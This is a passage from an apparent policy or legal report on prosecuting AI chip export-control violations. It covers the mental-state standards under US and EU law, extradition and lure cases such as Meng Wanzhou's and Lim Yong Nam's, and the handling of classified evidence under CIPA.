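Prosecutors used an individual's deal against Huawei, the reverse of the usual pattern. They told the jury that a top executive's agreement with the government would secure Huawei's conviction, according to Law360's *Feds' NY RICO Case Against Huawei Packs A Punch, Jury Told*. That agreement was almost certainly the 2021 deferred prosecution agreement of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, who had admitted misleading a bank about the company's business in Iran.

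The court can fine Huawei and put it on probation, but the threat of losing access to US technology, which worked on ZTE, has lost most of its force. This is because the United States already put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and the company has since developed its own chips with Chinese suppliers.

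## What must a prosecutor prove about knowledge and intent?

To imprison someone for breaking American export controls, prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused knew the conduct was illegal. An honest mistake about the law, like the one BIS accepted that Applied Materials had made, is not a crime under the main export control statute. In AI chip cases, the main dispute is often over what the accused knew, because buying servers and shipping them abroad is otherwise ordinary business.

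### The three main crimes

| Statute | Forbidden conduct | State of mind | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Breaking the export rules or the terms of a license, or attempting, conspiring or helping to do so | Willfully | 20 years and $1 million |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Breaking sanctions and other orders issued under emergency powers, or attempting, conspiring or helping to do so | Willfully | 20 years and $1 million |
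| Smuggling statute | Exporting goods contrary to any American law, or buying, hiding or moving them beforehand | Fraudulently or knowingly | 10 years and a fine |

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the statute behind the chip rules. Its list of offenses, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, includes buying, selling, storing, financing or transporting an item "with knowledge that a violation" has occurred or is about to occur, so a warehouse owner or a reseller can break the law without sending anything abroad. People who have made a statement to the Commerce Department about an export must also correct it if they learn something that would alert "a reasonably prudent person" to a change in the facts. A person can breach this duty through carelessness, but commits a crime only by doing so willfully.

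IEEPA lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries during a declared emergency, and prosecutors use it mainly against people who break sanctions. Since Congress changed the law in 2024, the U.S. Code's *§ 1705. Penalties* has given prosecutors ten years to bring charges, compared with the usual five for federal crimes.

The smuggling statute, in the U.S. Code's *§ 554. Smuggling goods from the United States*, carries a shorter maximum sentence but applies to exports that break any American law or regulation. Prosecutors used both charges in Operation Gatekeeper. According to the Justice Department, Yuan faces up to 20 years for conspiring to break the Export Control Reform Act, while Gong faces up to 10 for conspiring to smuggle.

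### What "willfully" means

The leading case on the meaning of "willfully" is the Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan sent other people to buy pistols in Ohio, assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners. He had no federal license to deal in firearms, but prosecutors had no evidence that he knew the law required one. The majority upheld his conviction because his methods showed that he knew his conduct was unlawful, and he did not have to know which rule he was breaking.

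"Knowingly" is usually less demanding, because it requires knowledge of the facts but not of the law. On that reading, a person who knowingly ships restricted chips to China without a license could be guilty of smuggling without having heard of the ban. But when the accused only helped before the export, the smuggling statute requires proof that the helper knew someone intended to export the goods illegally. A defense lawyer could argue that the same requirement should apply to the exporter.

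The Supreme Court has made exceptions for tax crimes and for splitting up bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. In those cases, prosecutors must prove that the accused knew of the specific legal duty, because the laws are so technical that people can break them innocently. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit refused to extend the exception to military exports, reasoning that only educated people with unusual access to military technology can commit the crime. That reasoning applies less well to AI servers, which anyone with enough money can try to buy from a reseller. A trader charged over a chip that scores just above the limit would have a fair argument for the exception, though the argument would help little if the trader had also relabeled the boxes.

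Appeals courts have worked out much of the detail in weapons cases. The Arms Export Control Act also punishes willful violations, and the State Department's Munitions List covers the goods that need a license under it. In *United States v. Burden* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found that most appeals courts require proof that the accused knew it was illegal to export the item without a license, but not that the accused knew about the list. The Fifth and Seventh Circuits have also required proof that the accused knew the list covered the item. The D.C. Circuit gave those decisions little weight because they did not consider the Supreme Court's later cases.

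The difference could matter in Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston case, because Houston is in the Fifth Circuit. That circuit's model jury instruction for weapons exports, as the defendants in *Burden* quoted it, requires proof that the accused knew a license was necessary. Chip exports fall under a different statute, so a Houston judge would not have to use the instruction, but the defense can ask for it.

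Pheerayuth Burden, who ran the freight business in the D.C. case, had shipped rifle magazines and a grenade-launcher mount to Thailand. He admitted hiding gun parts among other goods and falsifying customs declarations, but told agents that he did it to evade Thai customs and taxes. The judges agreed that prosecutors had to show Burden knew the export from the United States was illegal, and that knowing the import into Thailand was illegal was not enough. The court threw out the convictions on the separate ground that the government had deported a key witness without first trying to secure his presence at trial.

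An accused chip smuggler could make the same argument about false labels. A label that hides Nvidia's name might deceive American export officers, but it might also deceive thieves or foreign tax inspectors. Prosecutors therefore need evidence of whom the accused wanted to fool.

### Why lawful goods make intent the main battleground

A server dealer accused of supplying a smuggler can argue that the trade is normally legal. Hospitals, universities and chatbot companies buy the same machines, and the dealer may have done exactly what other dealers do every day. Tesch's lawyer made this kind of argument about Zyklon B in 1946. Someone caught with a suitcase of heroin can deny knowing what was in it, but cannot claim that the heroin trade is normally legal.

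Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so they ask jurors to infer knowledge from lies, odd prices, secret messages and warnings to the accused. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that a warehouse worker in the Operation Gatekeeper case described getting relabeling orders in an encrypted group chat and being paid in cash. Both facts suggest secrecy, but many honest businesses use encrypted chat, and the cash might only show that the employer was avoiding payroll taxes. Two older cases show how differently appeals judges can treat such evidence.

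### Pulungan, who lied but did not know the rule

In 2007, Doli Pulungan tried to buy 100 riflescopes in the United States and send them to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. He chose that route because his clients had told him about an American embargo on military exports to Indonesia, but the embargo had ended two years earlier. Prosecutors instead charged him with trying to export the scopes without a license, and a judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison.

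The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Pulungan* (2009) reversed the conviction. The government had conceded that it must prove Pulungan knew the scopes were on the Munitions List and needed a license. It relied on three kinds of evidence:

- He had printed web pages from a dealer, one of which said in bold red type, "We cannot export this item outside the U.S."
- He had lied to business associates about how many scopes he wanted and where they were going, and had offered $1,000 for scopes that shops sold for $700.
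- His emails and notes showed that he thought military exports to Indonesia were illegal.

The judges dismissed the web pages because a seller may refuse to ship abroad for commercial reasons. They pointed out that Amazon had the same restriction on a brand of orange chocolate. They accepted that the lies, the price and the notes showed a guilty mind. But this did not prove that Pulungan knew about the licensing rule, because he thought he was breaking an embargo that no longer existed.

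He might well have lost in a court that followed *Bryan* more closely, since he believed that sending the scopes to Indonesia was illegal. The outcome depended heavily on the government's concession, which the judges said they did not have to endorse.

The State Department had also made its own case harder. The published rule covered scopes "manufactured to military specifications", and officials decided in 2003 that this model qualified but told only the manufacturer. The judges suggested listing the tested models in the regulation. Chip controls avoid most of this problem because the threshold is a published number and buyers can look up a chip's performance. An AI agreement that banned "dangerous" chips without naming models or setting a performance threshold would have the same problem.

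Prosecutors lost part of another case for a related reason. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei sold tens of millions of dollars' worth of electronics to China between 1996 and 2008, with what the First Circuit (2013) called "little regard" for whether the parts needed a license. The court upheld 15 of Wu's 17 export convictions, according to the Justice Department, but vacated the other two, which involved the Munitions List, because the jury instructions were inadequate.

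### Roth, who had heard the rule many times

John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, began working in 2004 on an Air Force project to control small military drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The work was under export control, so showing the data to a foreign student in Knoxville counted as an export, just as sending it abroad did. Roth gave access to two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, and in May 2006 he took project reports to China on paper and on a flash drive. A jury convicted him on fifteen export counts and two others.

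Several people had warned Roth. A colleague told him which category the funding came from, and Roth knew that this category carried export controls. He signed a subcontract acknowledging the controls. The university's export control officer concluded that the controls covered the data and told him not to take anything from the current phase abroad, and his colleague got him to promise that he wouldn't. The laptop he took to China also held a related funding proposal with an export control warning on all but one page.

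Roth argued that he had never opened the proposal on the trip and so could not have known its contents. The Sixth Circuit judges rejected this because he had helped plan the work and knew it used essentially the same technology as the Air Force project. They also rejected his claim that the controls did not yet apply because the team would test the devices on a civilian aircraft first.

Roth lost even though he had discussed his plans with the university's export officer, while Pulungan lied and went free. The difference is that Roth had been warned more than once what the rule was and that it applied to his work, whereas nobody had told Pulungan the real reason his export was illegal. Roth's case is also more relevant to AI engineers than most smuggling cases, because his crime was mostly about sharing research. An engineer who trains a forbidden model after the company's lawyers have advised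 against it would leave a similar record of having been warned.

### When not asking counts as knowing

If a trader suspects the truth but avoids confirming it, courts can treat that as knowledge. This is called conscious avoidance or willful blindness. The current test comes from a Supreme Court patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a French company's deep fryer from a model sold in Hong Kong, which had no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to look for patents but didn't mention the copying.

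The majority required that the accused believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Pentalpha met both requirements. Recklessness is not enough, nor is negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, writing that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not stretch a law by analogy. He reasoned that a person can think something is probably true and still sincerely conclude that it is not. He also objected that the Court, in a civil case and without hearing from criminal defense lawyers, appeared to be approving the doctrine for all federal crimes involving knowledge. He argued that jurors can already infer real knowledge from attempts to avoid evidence. That inference may be enough in most smuggling cases, because a jury that hears about deleted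 messages and unasked questions can decide that the accused knew.

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define knowledge more broadly than *Global-Tech* does. Their definition includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. *Global-Tech* requires a deliberate step to avoid the truth, but under the regulations, seeing the evidence and carrying on can be enough. This definition determines whether a company needs a license or has broken a rule that depends on knowledge. Convicting an individual of a crime still requires willfulness, so a trader can have "knowledge" under the regulations and owe a civil penalty without having committed a crime.

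Conscious avoidance is more useful for proving that a defendant knew the facts than that the defendant knew the law. It can help prove that a dealer knew the servers were going to China. It is less clear whether a dealer who avoided reading the export rules can be treated as knowing that the sale was illegal.

### Warnings, letters and certificates

Governments can make knowledge easier to prove by telling traders about the rules and recording that they did so. BIS publishes lists of warning signs, or red flags, and advises exporters to resolve any they notice before going ahead. It also warns companies not to block information that would normally reach them. Its May 2025 guidance on AI chips added red flags specific to that trade. Publishing a list does not prove that a particular trader read it, but a copy in the trader's inbox is useful evidence of that.

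Letters to individual companies are stronger evidence. In some, BIS warns that a particular customer may be diverting goods. In others, BIS tells the company that it needs a license for a certain product or buyer, as it told Applied Materials about SMIC. A manager who has received such a letter can hardly claim not to have known that a rule existed, but may still misunderstand what it covers.

Staff training has a similar effect. *United States v. Bishop*, in the South Carolina Law Review, describes the appeal of a man convicted of trying to ship ammunition abroad. He argued that prosecutors had shown only that he knew he was breaking an administrative policy. He lost, partly because he had been trained in the rules.

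An end-use certificate is a signed statement from the buyer about who will use the goods, where and for what. After Operation Gatekeeper, the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advised companies to consider requesting one even from American buyers. Signing requires a dishonest buyer to lie in writing and puts little burden on honest buyers.

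Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer, obtained specialized microwave chips for China. The manufacturer required an export compliance questionnaire, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). The Justice Department reported that an associate of Shih posed as a domestic customer who would use the chips only in the United States. Because the chips had both commercial and military uses, they were weak evidence of intent on their own, but the false story showed that Shih was hiding the export. He was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

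Certificates can also protect a guilty seller, who can appear diligent by collecting signed forms without checking them. *Global-Tech* suggests that the forms would not help a seller who knew the answers were probably false. Pentalpha had a letter from its lawyer, but the judges treated it as evidence against the company because Pentalpha had withheld the one fact that would have made the lawyer's search useful.

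### Europe's lower standard

The European Union chose a lower standard in Directive 2024/1226, which requires most member states to make breaches of EU sanctions a crime. Most offenses require intent, but for trade in military goods and listed dual-use items, member states must also punish serious negligence. A trader can therefore be guilty without knowing that the goods would reach a forbidden buyer, if the trader's failure to find out was bad enough. The directive does not define serious negligence, so the threshold may vary by country.

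The directive applies only to sanctions, not to the EU's ordinary export licensing rules. It would cover listed chips sent to Russia, but not the same chips sent to an ordinary company in China, because EU sanctions do not ban AI chip exports to China as a whole.

### One sale under different standards

Suppose Ana, a reseller in Ohio, sells 20 servers with restricted chips to a new American customer. The sale has several warning signs: the customer registered its company six weeks ago, pays 20 percent above the market price from a bank account in Hong Kong, wants the servers delivered to a freight forwarder, and will not name a data center. The customer then ships the servers to China without a license.

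Ana sold the servers inside the United States, so she did not need a license herself. Her guilt depends on what she knew about the customer's plans. The last column of the table covers the same sale in Europe, with listed chips that end up in Russia in breach of sanctions. The table includes recklessness only for comparison, because it is not enough to convict under the American export statutes. The table assumes Ana knew that exporting these chips to the country in question without a license was illegal.

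| What Ana thought and did | Willful crime in the US | "Knowledge" under US export rules | Recklessness | Serious negligence in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the warning signs | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Saw a one-in-four risk of diversion and sold anyway | No | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Thought diversion highly probable and asked nothing | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thought it highly probable and told staff not to ask | Yes, through conscious avoidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
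| Knew the customer's plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row is the hardest case for an American jury. Ana took no active step to avoid the truth, so *Global-Tech* may not apply, but jurors could still decide that someone who saw all this and sold anyway actually knew. One message telling a salesperson to skip the end-use form would make the case much easier to prove.

Her beliefs about the law could also change the result. Suppose Ana knew the servers were going to China, but had read that the president was allowing H200 sales there and honestly thought no license was needed. Prosecutors could prove the facts but not that she acted willfully. Jurors might not believe her, especially if she had hidden the sale, but they would have to acquit if they had a reasonable doubt.

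### The risk to careless but innocent traders

Warning signs look more conclusive after an arrest than they do on the day of the sale. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 percent of new customers are smugglers, and that Ana's three signs appear together in 80 percent of smugglers and 5 percent of honest customers. Among 1,000 new customers:

smugglers with the signs = 80% × 20 = 16

honest customers with the signs = 5% × 980 = 49

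chance that a customer with the signs is a smuggler = 16 ÷ (16 + 49) ≈ 25%

On these numbers, three out of four customers who look suspicious are honest. Jurors would see only the smuggler, not the 49 start-ups that had new offices and disorganized buyers. If sellers could go to prison for misjudging such customers, many would turn away anyone who looked risky, which would hurt small companies and customers with Chinese names.

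The argument for a lower standard is that requiring proof of willfulness can reward ignorance. A company that trains its staff and circulates BIS's guidance creates evidence that it knew the rules, while one that never reads them can more plausibly claim it didn't know them. A negligence standard removes that advantage. A 25 percent chance of supplying a smuggler is also high when the seller could reduce it by asking which data center will run the servers and then calling that data center.

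Civil penalties can deal with much of this carelessness without sending anyone to prison. Lawmakers could also require sellers to obtain and verify an end-use certificate for every large order of AI chips, and make willful failure a crime. Prosecutors would have to prove that the seller knew about this duty and ignored it, but not what the seller believed about the buyer. Honest sellers could protect themselves by doing the checks, though a smuggler with convincing forged papers could still deceive them.

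## How can a suspect in another country be brought to trial?

Prosecutors can ask the other country to extradite or deport the suspect, trick the suspect into traveling, or wait for them to travel anyway. These methods all usually depend on a government willing to make the arrest. China, where most smuggled AI chips go, forbids extraditing its own citizens. Foreign suspects in procurement cases have therefore often reached American courts only after leaving home for a holiday, a trade show or a meeting with a supposed supplier.

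In the main American AI chip cases, agents have so far made their arrests inside the United States. Chang, the fugitive in the Supermicro case, lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. The most comparable recent extradition involved other electronics. On October 15, 2026, Sweden extradited Alexander Suvorov, a Russian charged with smuggling, money laundering and violating the Export Control Reform Act, according to The Insider's *Sweden extradites to the U.S. a Russian national* (2026). Prosecutors say he sent American microelectronic components to Russia through a front company in Hong Kong (U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested and Extradited to New York* (2026)). Sweden is bound by EU sanctions on Russia, which probably made this request easier to grant than one over AI servers sent to China would be.

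### From request to surrender

Extradition normally requires a treaty. The United States has treaties with more than a hundred countries, according to the Congressional Research Service, but not with China. Some countries will extradite without a treaty, usually in return for a promise to do the same.

Under the policy in the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Extradition And Related Matters*, a specialist office in the department approves each extradition request, and the State Department sends it through diplomatic channels. American prosecutors may not ask foreign police for an arrest themselves. The file includes the prosecutor's account of the facts, the text of the relevant laws and evidence of the suspect's identity. If the suspect might flee, the department can first ask for a provisional arrest. The suspect then goes free unless the department delivers the full file by a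 deadline, which ranges from 30 days to three months depending on the treaty.

What happens next varies by country. Department of Justice Canada's *General Overview of the Canadian Extradition Process* describes three stages. Officials first decide whether to start proceedings. A judge then holds a hearing to decide whether the evidence would justify a trial if the conduct had taken place in Canada. Finally, the minister of justice decides whether to surrender the suspect, and must refuse if surrender would be unjust or oppressive. The suspect can challenge both the judge's and the minister's decisions in court, so a contested case can last for years. In the United States, the secretary of state makes the final decision on surrender.

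Treaties also let governments refuse some extradition requests. One common exception covers political offenses, and Arnold & Porter gives treason and espionage as typical examples. American courts read the exception narrowly and generally require a link to a violent upheaval such as a war or rebellion. A broker who smuggled chips for money would be unlikely to qualify for it, but an engineer accused of stealing AI secrets for a government might persuade a foreign court that the charge was really espionage.

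Many countries also refuse to surrender their own nationals, which the Congressional Research Service calls "probably the greatest single obstacle to extradition". Newer treaties often require a country that refuses on this ground to consider prosecuting the suspect in its own courts, but that helps little if its government ordered the conduct.

Even if an extradition request succeeds, the rule of specialty normally limits the trial to the offenses covered by the extradition. Prosecutors who find evidence of a second scheme on the suspect's phone may need the other country's consent before charging it. Extradition also does not bring in witnesses, so it could not have made Tahir or Wisser testify against Lerch in Germany.

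### Singapore frees one suspect and surrenders another

Dual criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, is especially hard to satisfy in export cases because countries control different goods. In 2012, Singapore applied the rule to four suspects and found that it was met for two of them but not for the other two.

Prosecutors accused Lim Yong Nam and Wong Yuh Lan of helping to send 6,000 American radio modules to Iran through Singapore. American sanctions prohibited this, but at the time Singapore did not require a permit to send such goods to Iran. The Singapore High Court freed both in *Wong Yuh Lan v Public Prosecutor and other matters* (2012). The court held that lying about the destination was not cheating under Singapore law, because the Singapore authorities would have let the modules leave anyway. The judge wrote that extraditing them would amount to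 "the enforcement of another country's trade policies which differed from ours".

The other two suspects, Lim Kow Seng and Hia Soo Gan Benson, were accused of conspiring to export military antennas from the United States without a license. Their deception had made a difference, because American customs officers would have stopped the antennas if they had known what the items were. The judge treated this as cheating and refused to free the men. They later pleaded guilty in the United States and were sentenced to about three years each.

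The judge also had to match the offense to a list of extraditable crimes that Britain and the United States had agreed in 1931, and chose obtaining goods by false pretenses. Such lists don't include unauthorized AI training. Newer treaties avoid the problem by covering any sufficiently serious act that is a crime in both countries. An AI agreement could also add its offenses to its members' existing extradition treaties, using a clause found in treaties on cross-border crime.

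Lim Yong Nam's victory protected him only in Singapore. In October 2014 he took a ferry to the Indonesian island of Batam for a trade show, and police arrested him at the terminal. Indonesia had no extradition treaty with the United States, but a judge there approved the extradition request (Burns, 2016). Indonesia surrendered him in April 2016. A year later an American court sentenced him to 40 months in prison (IELR Blog, *Singaporian Man Sentenced to 40 Months in U.S. Courts*, 2017).

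### Meng Wanzhou in Canada

Canadian police arrested Meng, Huawei's finance chief, at Vancouver airport in December 2018. American prosecutors accused her of lying to an HSBC executive in Hong Kong in 2013. She had described Skycom, a company operating in Iran, as a business partner of Huawei, when Huawei controlled it. HSBC handled dollar payments through the United States, so serving Skycom exposed the bank to penalties under American sanctions.

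Canada had already repealed most of its sanctions on Iran, so Meng's lawyers argued that her statements could not have put a bank in Canada at risk of a penalty and therefore could not have been fraud there. Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes rejected the argument in *United States v. Meng* (2020).

Fraud in Canada requires a dishonest act that causes a loss or a real risk of one. The Canadian government argued that misleading a lender was risky enough in itself, but Holmes agreed with Meng that the risk to HSBC came from American sanctions, and found no evidence of any other. The remaining question was whether a Canadian judge could take foreign sanctions into account.

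Holmes held that a judge who imagines the conduct taking place in Canada must also imagine the legal context that gave it meaning. A Canadian court did this in 1905 when it considered Californian law to decide whether a false oath sworn in California amounted to perjury. Holmes added that Canada could prosecute someone who lied in Canada to an American bank and so exposed the bank to American penalties. If a Canadian trial court could use foreign law to explain the harm, a judge in an extradition hearing could too.

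Holmes considered the objection that this could make Canada help enforce foreign laws it finds abhorrent, such as slavery laws. She answered that sanctions on Iran were not fundamentally contrary to Canadian values, and that the minister could still refuse an unjust surrender, which leaves a good deal to the minister's judgment.

Conflict of Laws' *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* describes a separate objection, made in an affidavit to the Canadian court, that the American prosecution itself violated international law. Meng was Chinese, HSBC is British and the meeting took place in Hong Kong. The main American connection was that payments later passed through HSBC's subsidiary in the United States.

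The proceedings ended in a deal before a judge had ruled on the evidence or a minister had decided whether to surrender Meng. On September 24, 2021, she admitted making untrue statements but did not plead guilty, and the United States withdrew its extradition request. The deal required no continuing cooperation from her, according to the South China Morning Post's *No crime and no punishment as Meng Wanzhou admits wrongdoing without guilt*. In December 2022, a judge in Brooklyn dismissed the charges with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring them again (BusinessLIVE (2022)).

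Canada suffered serious consequences for cooperating. China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, shortly after Meng's arrest, and freed them when she was allowed to leave, as DW reported. In 2021, North Korea cut off diplomatic relations with Malaysia after Malaysia extradited the North Korean businessman Mun Chol Myong to the United States. A country with no stake in the original dispute therefore has good reason to avoid making such an arrest.

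The Canadian and Singaporean rulings give prosecutors a reason to charge deception where they can. A chip broker who lies to a server company about the customer may have committed fraud in many countries, whatever their export rules. But an engineer who trains a prohibited model on chips that a state laboratory already owns may not have deceived anyone, so extradition would depend on whether the host country has made the training itself a crime.

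### Undercover sales and lures

In an undercover sale, agents pose as a supplier willing to export without a license. The buyer then explains, in emails or on tape, what the goods are for and how to hide them. This can supply the proof of intent that shipping records often lack.

A lure is a trick that draws a suspect out of a country that will not surrender them, so that they can be arrested in the United States, in international waters or in a third country that will hand them over. Some lures are elaborate, but the U.S. Department of Justice also counts a phone call inviting the suspect to a party in the United States. Before using a lure, prosecutors must consult the department's international specialists and get approval from a senior official in its Criminal Division.

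The department has practical reasons for caution, because a government may see luring someone from its territory as a breach of its sovereignty or even a crime. Some countries also refuse to extradite a person who was tricked into going there, so a badly chosen meeting place can ruin the plan.

American courts can usually try a suspect even if he was tricked or forced into coming. In Ker v. Illinois (1886), the Supreme Court let stand the conviction of a man kidnapped in Peru by an agent who had proper extradition papers but didn't use them. It did the same in Frisbie v. Collins (1952), after Michigan officers had forcibly seized a man in Chicago.

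The most controversial case is United States v. Alvarez-Machain (1992). American drug agents had paid Mexicans to abduct a doctor from Guadalajara, whom they suspected of keeping an American agent alive so that others could go on torturing him. The majority held that an American court could try the doctor because the extradition treaty with Mexico did not expressly forbid abduction. Three justices dissented, arguing that a treaty with a detailed surrender procedure makes little sense if either side can ignore it. The trial judge later acquitted the doctor for lack of evidence. Justice Department policy now requires advance approval for any such abduction.

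Courts elsewhere are often stricter. South Africa's highest appeal court overturned a treason conviction in 1991 because agents had abducted the defendant from Swaziland. Two years later, Britain's House of Lords held that English courts could refuse to try someone if the authorities had ignored extradition procedures to bring that person to the country. Germany has distinguished trickery from force, and in 2003 its Constitutional Court allowed the extradition to the United States of a Yemeni cleric whom an undercover operation had lured to Frankfurt.

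A defendant caught in a sting may instead plead entrapment, meaning the government induced a crime the defendant was not already inclined to commit. Merely offering an opportunity to commit the crime is not entrapment. In Jacobson v. United States (1992), government agents sent a Nebraska farmer mail from invented organizations for 26 months before he ordered illegal pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the agents approached him.

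A professional procurement agent who has been asking American companies for restricted parts will usually fail that test. The defense is more likely to work for an ordinary server dealer who refused several times and gave in only when an undercover buyer doubled the price. European courts give more weight to how the police behaved. In Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that officers had made a trial unfair by inciting a drug sale, since nothing suggested that the defendant would have committed the crime without them.

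### Four suspects and what happened to them

| Suspect | Alleged conduct | Arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asher Karni | Sending possible nuclear triggers to Pakistan | Denver, January 2004 | Three years in prison, August 2005 |
| Amir Ardebili | Buying military parts for Iran | Georgia, October 2007 | Five years in prison, December 2009 |
| Xu Yanjun | Trying to steal aircraft engine secrets for China | Belgium, April 2018 | 20 years in prison, November 2022; exchanged in November 2024 |
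| Li Fangwei (Karl Lee) | Evading sanctions while supplying Iran's missile program | None | Charged in April 2014; never in American custody |

Karni, an Israeli businessman living in South Africa, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps, electrical switches that can be used to break up kidney stones or detonate a nuclear weapon. After a tip, American agents had the manufacturer disable the first 66 before shipping them. Karni later flew to Colorado for a family skiing holiday, so agents didn't have to lure him to the United States. His Pakistani customer, Humayun Khan, stayed in Pakistan. American prosecutors charged Khan but never got him to court.

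Ardebili worked from Iran and spent several years dealing with undercover agents who posed as arms suppliers. He met them in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, where local police arrested him. Georgia extradited him in January 2008, and he pleaded guilty that May. Prosecutors kept the case secret until December 2009 while investigators used his laptop to pursue other suspects. If his contacts had known about the case, they might have changed their email addresses or stopped traveling.

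Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation, an American aircraft engine manufacturer. The engineer began cooperating with the FBI and mentioned a coming trip to Europe, and Xu traveled to Belgium to meet him. Belgium extradited Xu in October 2018, and a jury in Ohio convicted him in November 2021. His government post did not stop the trial, though other state employees may have stronger claims to immunity.

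Li, a Chinese businessman, stayed in China. American officials offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction and seized about $6.9 million linked to his front companies. They did not need Chinese help to seize the money because his companies' banks held dollar accounts at banks in the United States, and American law allowed the government to take matching sums from those accounts.

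Karni, Ardebili and Xu went on holiday or to business meetings in places that cooperated with US authorities but were not hostile to the men's own countries. AI engineers have similar reasons to travel, such as conferences, but a state laboratory can forbid its staff to go.

### Exchanges and dropped charges

Xu spent about six years and eight months in custody, roughly a third of his 20-year sentence. In November 2024 the United States released him and other Chinese prisoners, while China freed three Americans, including Mark Swidan, whom a Chinese court had sentenced to death. An intelligence officer who can expect his government to bargain for his release has less reason to fear a long sentence.

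The January 2016 exchange with Iran involved lower-level figures, businesspeople accused of breaking sanctions. President Obama granted clemency to seven people who had been convicted or were awaiting trial in the United States. The United States also dropped charges and withdrew international notices against 14 others abroad, whose extradition officials thought unlikely. Iran released four Americans as part of the deal.

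One of the 14, Seyed Jamili, was accused of obtaining pressure sensors for Iran's centrifuges through a Chinese businessman, Sihai Cheng. British police arrested Cheng at Heathrow airport, and Britain extradited him. Cheng was not part of the bargain with Iran, and a Boston judge sentenced him to nine years less than two weeks after the US government dropped its case against Jamili.

The case for such deals is strong when innocent people are in foreign prisons. But dropping charges lets a suspect travel and trade more freely, even if they would never have appeared in court, and it may teach governments that detaining foreigners works. Exchanges also mostly help suspects whose governments will make concessions to get them back, so they favor the staff of state projects over brokers whom no government tries to recover.

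### What an indictment achieves without an arrest

An indicted suspect risks arrest when traveling abroad. Prosecutors can ask Interpol, the international police organization, to circulate a Red Notice, which alerts its member countries that one of them wants the person arrested. Many countries will arrest someone on the notice alone, though others require a separate request. Interpol's constitution bars it from political and military cases, which could be a serious obstacle if the suspect works for a state AI project. If the suspect is American, the State Department can also revoke their passport, which may lead the country where they live to deport them.

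A public indictment can also warn suppliers and banks. A distributor that recognizes a person or front company named in the charges can refuse an order before any chips ship. This warning may be more useful than the remote chance of an arrest, but a network can evade it by creating new companies, as Li's repeatedly did.

Publicizing charges alerts suspects to the risk of traveling and reveals some of the evidence. Prosecutors can instead keep an indictment sealed and wait, which makes sense when they know that a suspect travels. But a public case does not always discourage travel. Lim boarded the ferry to Batam two years after a Singapore court had freed him.

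The Justice Department warns that if prosecutors neither seek a fugitive's extradition nor actively pursue other ways to secure the fugitive's return, a later arrest may lead to a dispute over the right to a speedy trial. Prosecutors can also ask the suspect's own country to prosecute. That may be a realistic option for Chang, since Taiwan has begun to prosecute chip smuggling itself. In Li's case, China would have had to punish a trade that American officials had spent years asking it to stop.

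## What happens when the evidence is secret?

If a fair trial depends on secret evidence that the government will not release, prosecutors usually have to drop the charge or settle for a lesser one. This happens in procurement cases because intelligence agencies often find the network first, through informants and message intercepts that they want to keep using. But defendants have a right to challenge the evidence, and those who once helped an intelligence agency may need its files to prove it.

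### The American procedure

In the United States, the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) of 1980 requires the two sides to settle most disputes over secret evidence before trial. Some defendants threaten to reveal secrets in court so that the government will drop the case, a tactic called graymail. Others need the secrets to defend themselves. Congress wanted judges to be able to tell these cases apart, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2012).

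Suppose prosecutors charge a broker with shipping chips to a banned training project. The broker replies that a CIA officer asked for the deliveries to continue so the agency could trace them. If a jury believed this, it might doubt that the broker acted willfully. The dispute would go through four steps.

1. The broker must tell the court and the prosecutors in writing which classified information the defense expects to reveal. The deadline is 30 days before trial unless the judge sets another. A broker who gives no notice may lose the right to use the information.
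2. The judge holds a hearing on whether each item is relevant and admissible, in private if the attorney general certifies that a public hearing could expose secrets. The government must tell the broker which information is at issue, though only in general terms if the broker has not seen it before. The judge must explain each ruling in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*.
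3. If the judge allows an item, the government can offer a replacement. Under the U.S. Code's *Classified Information Procedures Act*, this can be a statement admitting the facts that the secret would tend to prove. Prosecutors might admit that an American official asked the broker to keep shipping, without naming the officer. They can also offer a summary. The replacement must leave the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense", a test quoted by Lawfare.
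4. If no replacement is good enough, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the indictment, unless a milder remedy would be fairer, such as dropping some of the charges or deciding the disputed point in the broker's favor.

The last step has happened in practice. In 1989, a judge dismissed all charges against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica accused of lying about secret arms supplies to Nicaraguan rebels. Fernandez wanted to use classified information about CIA stations and programs in the region, and the attorney general refused to release it.

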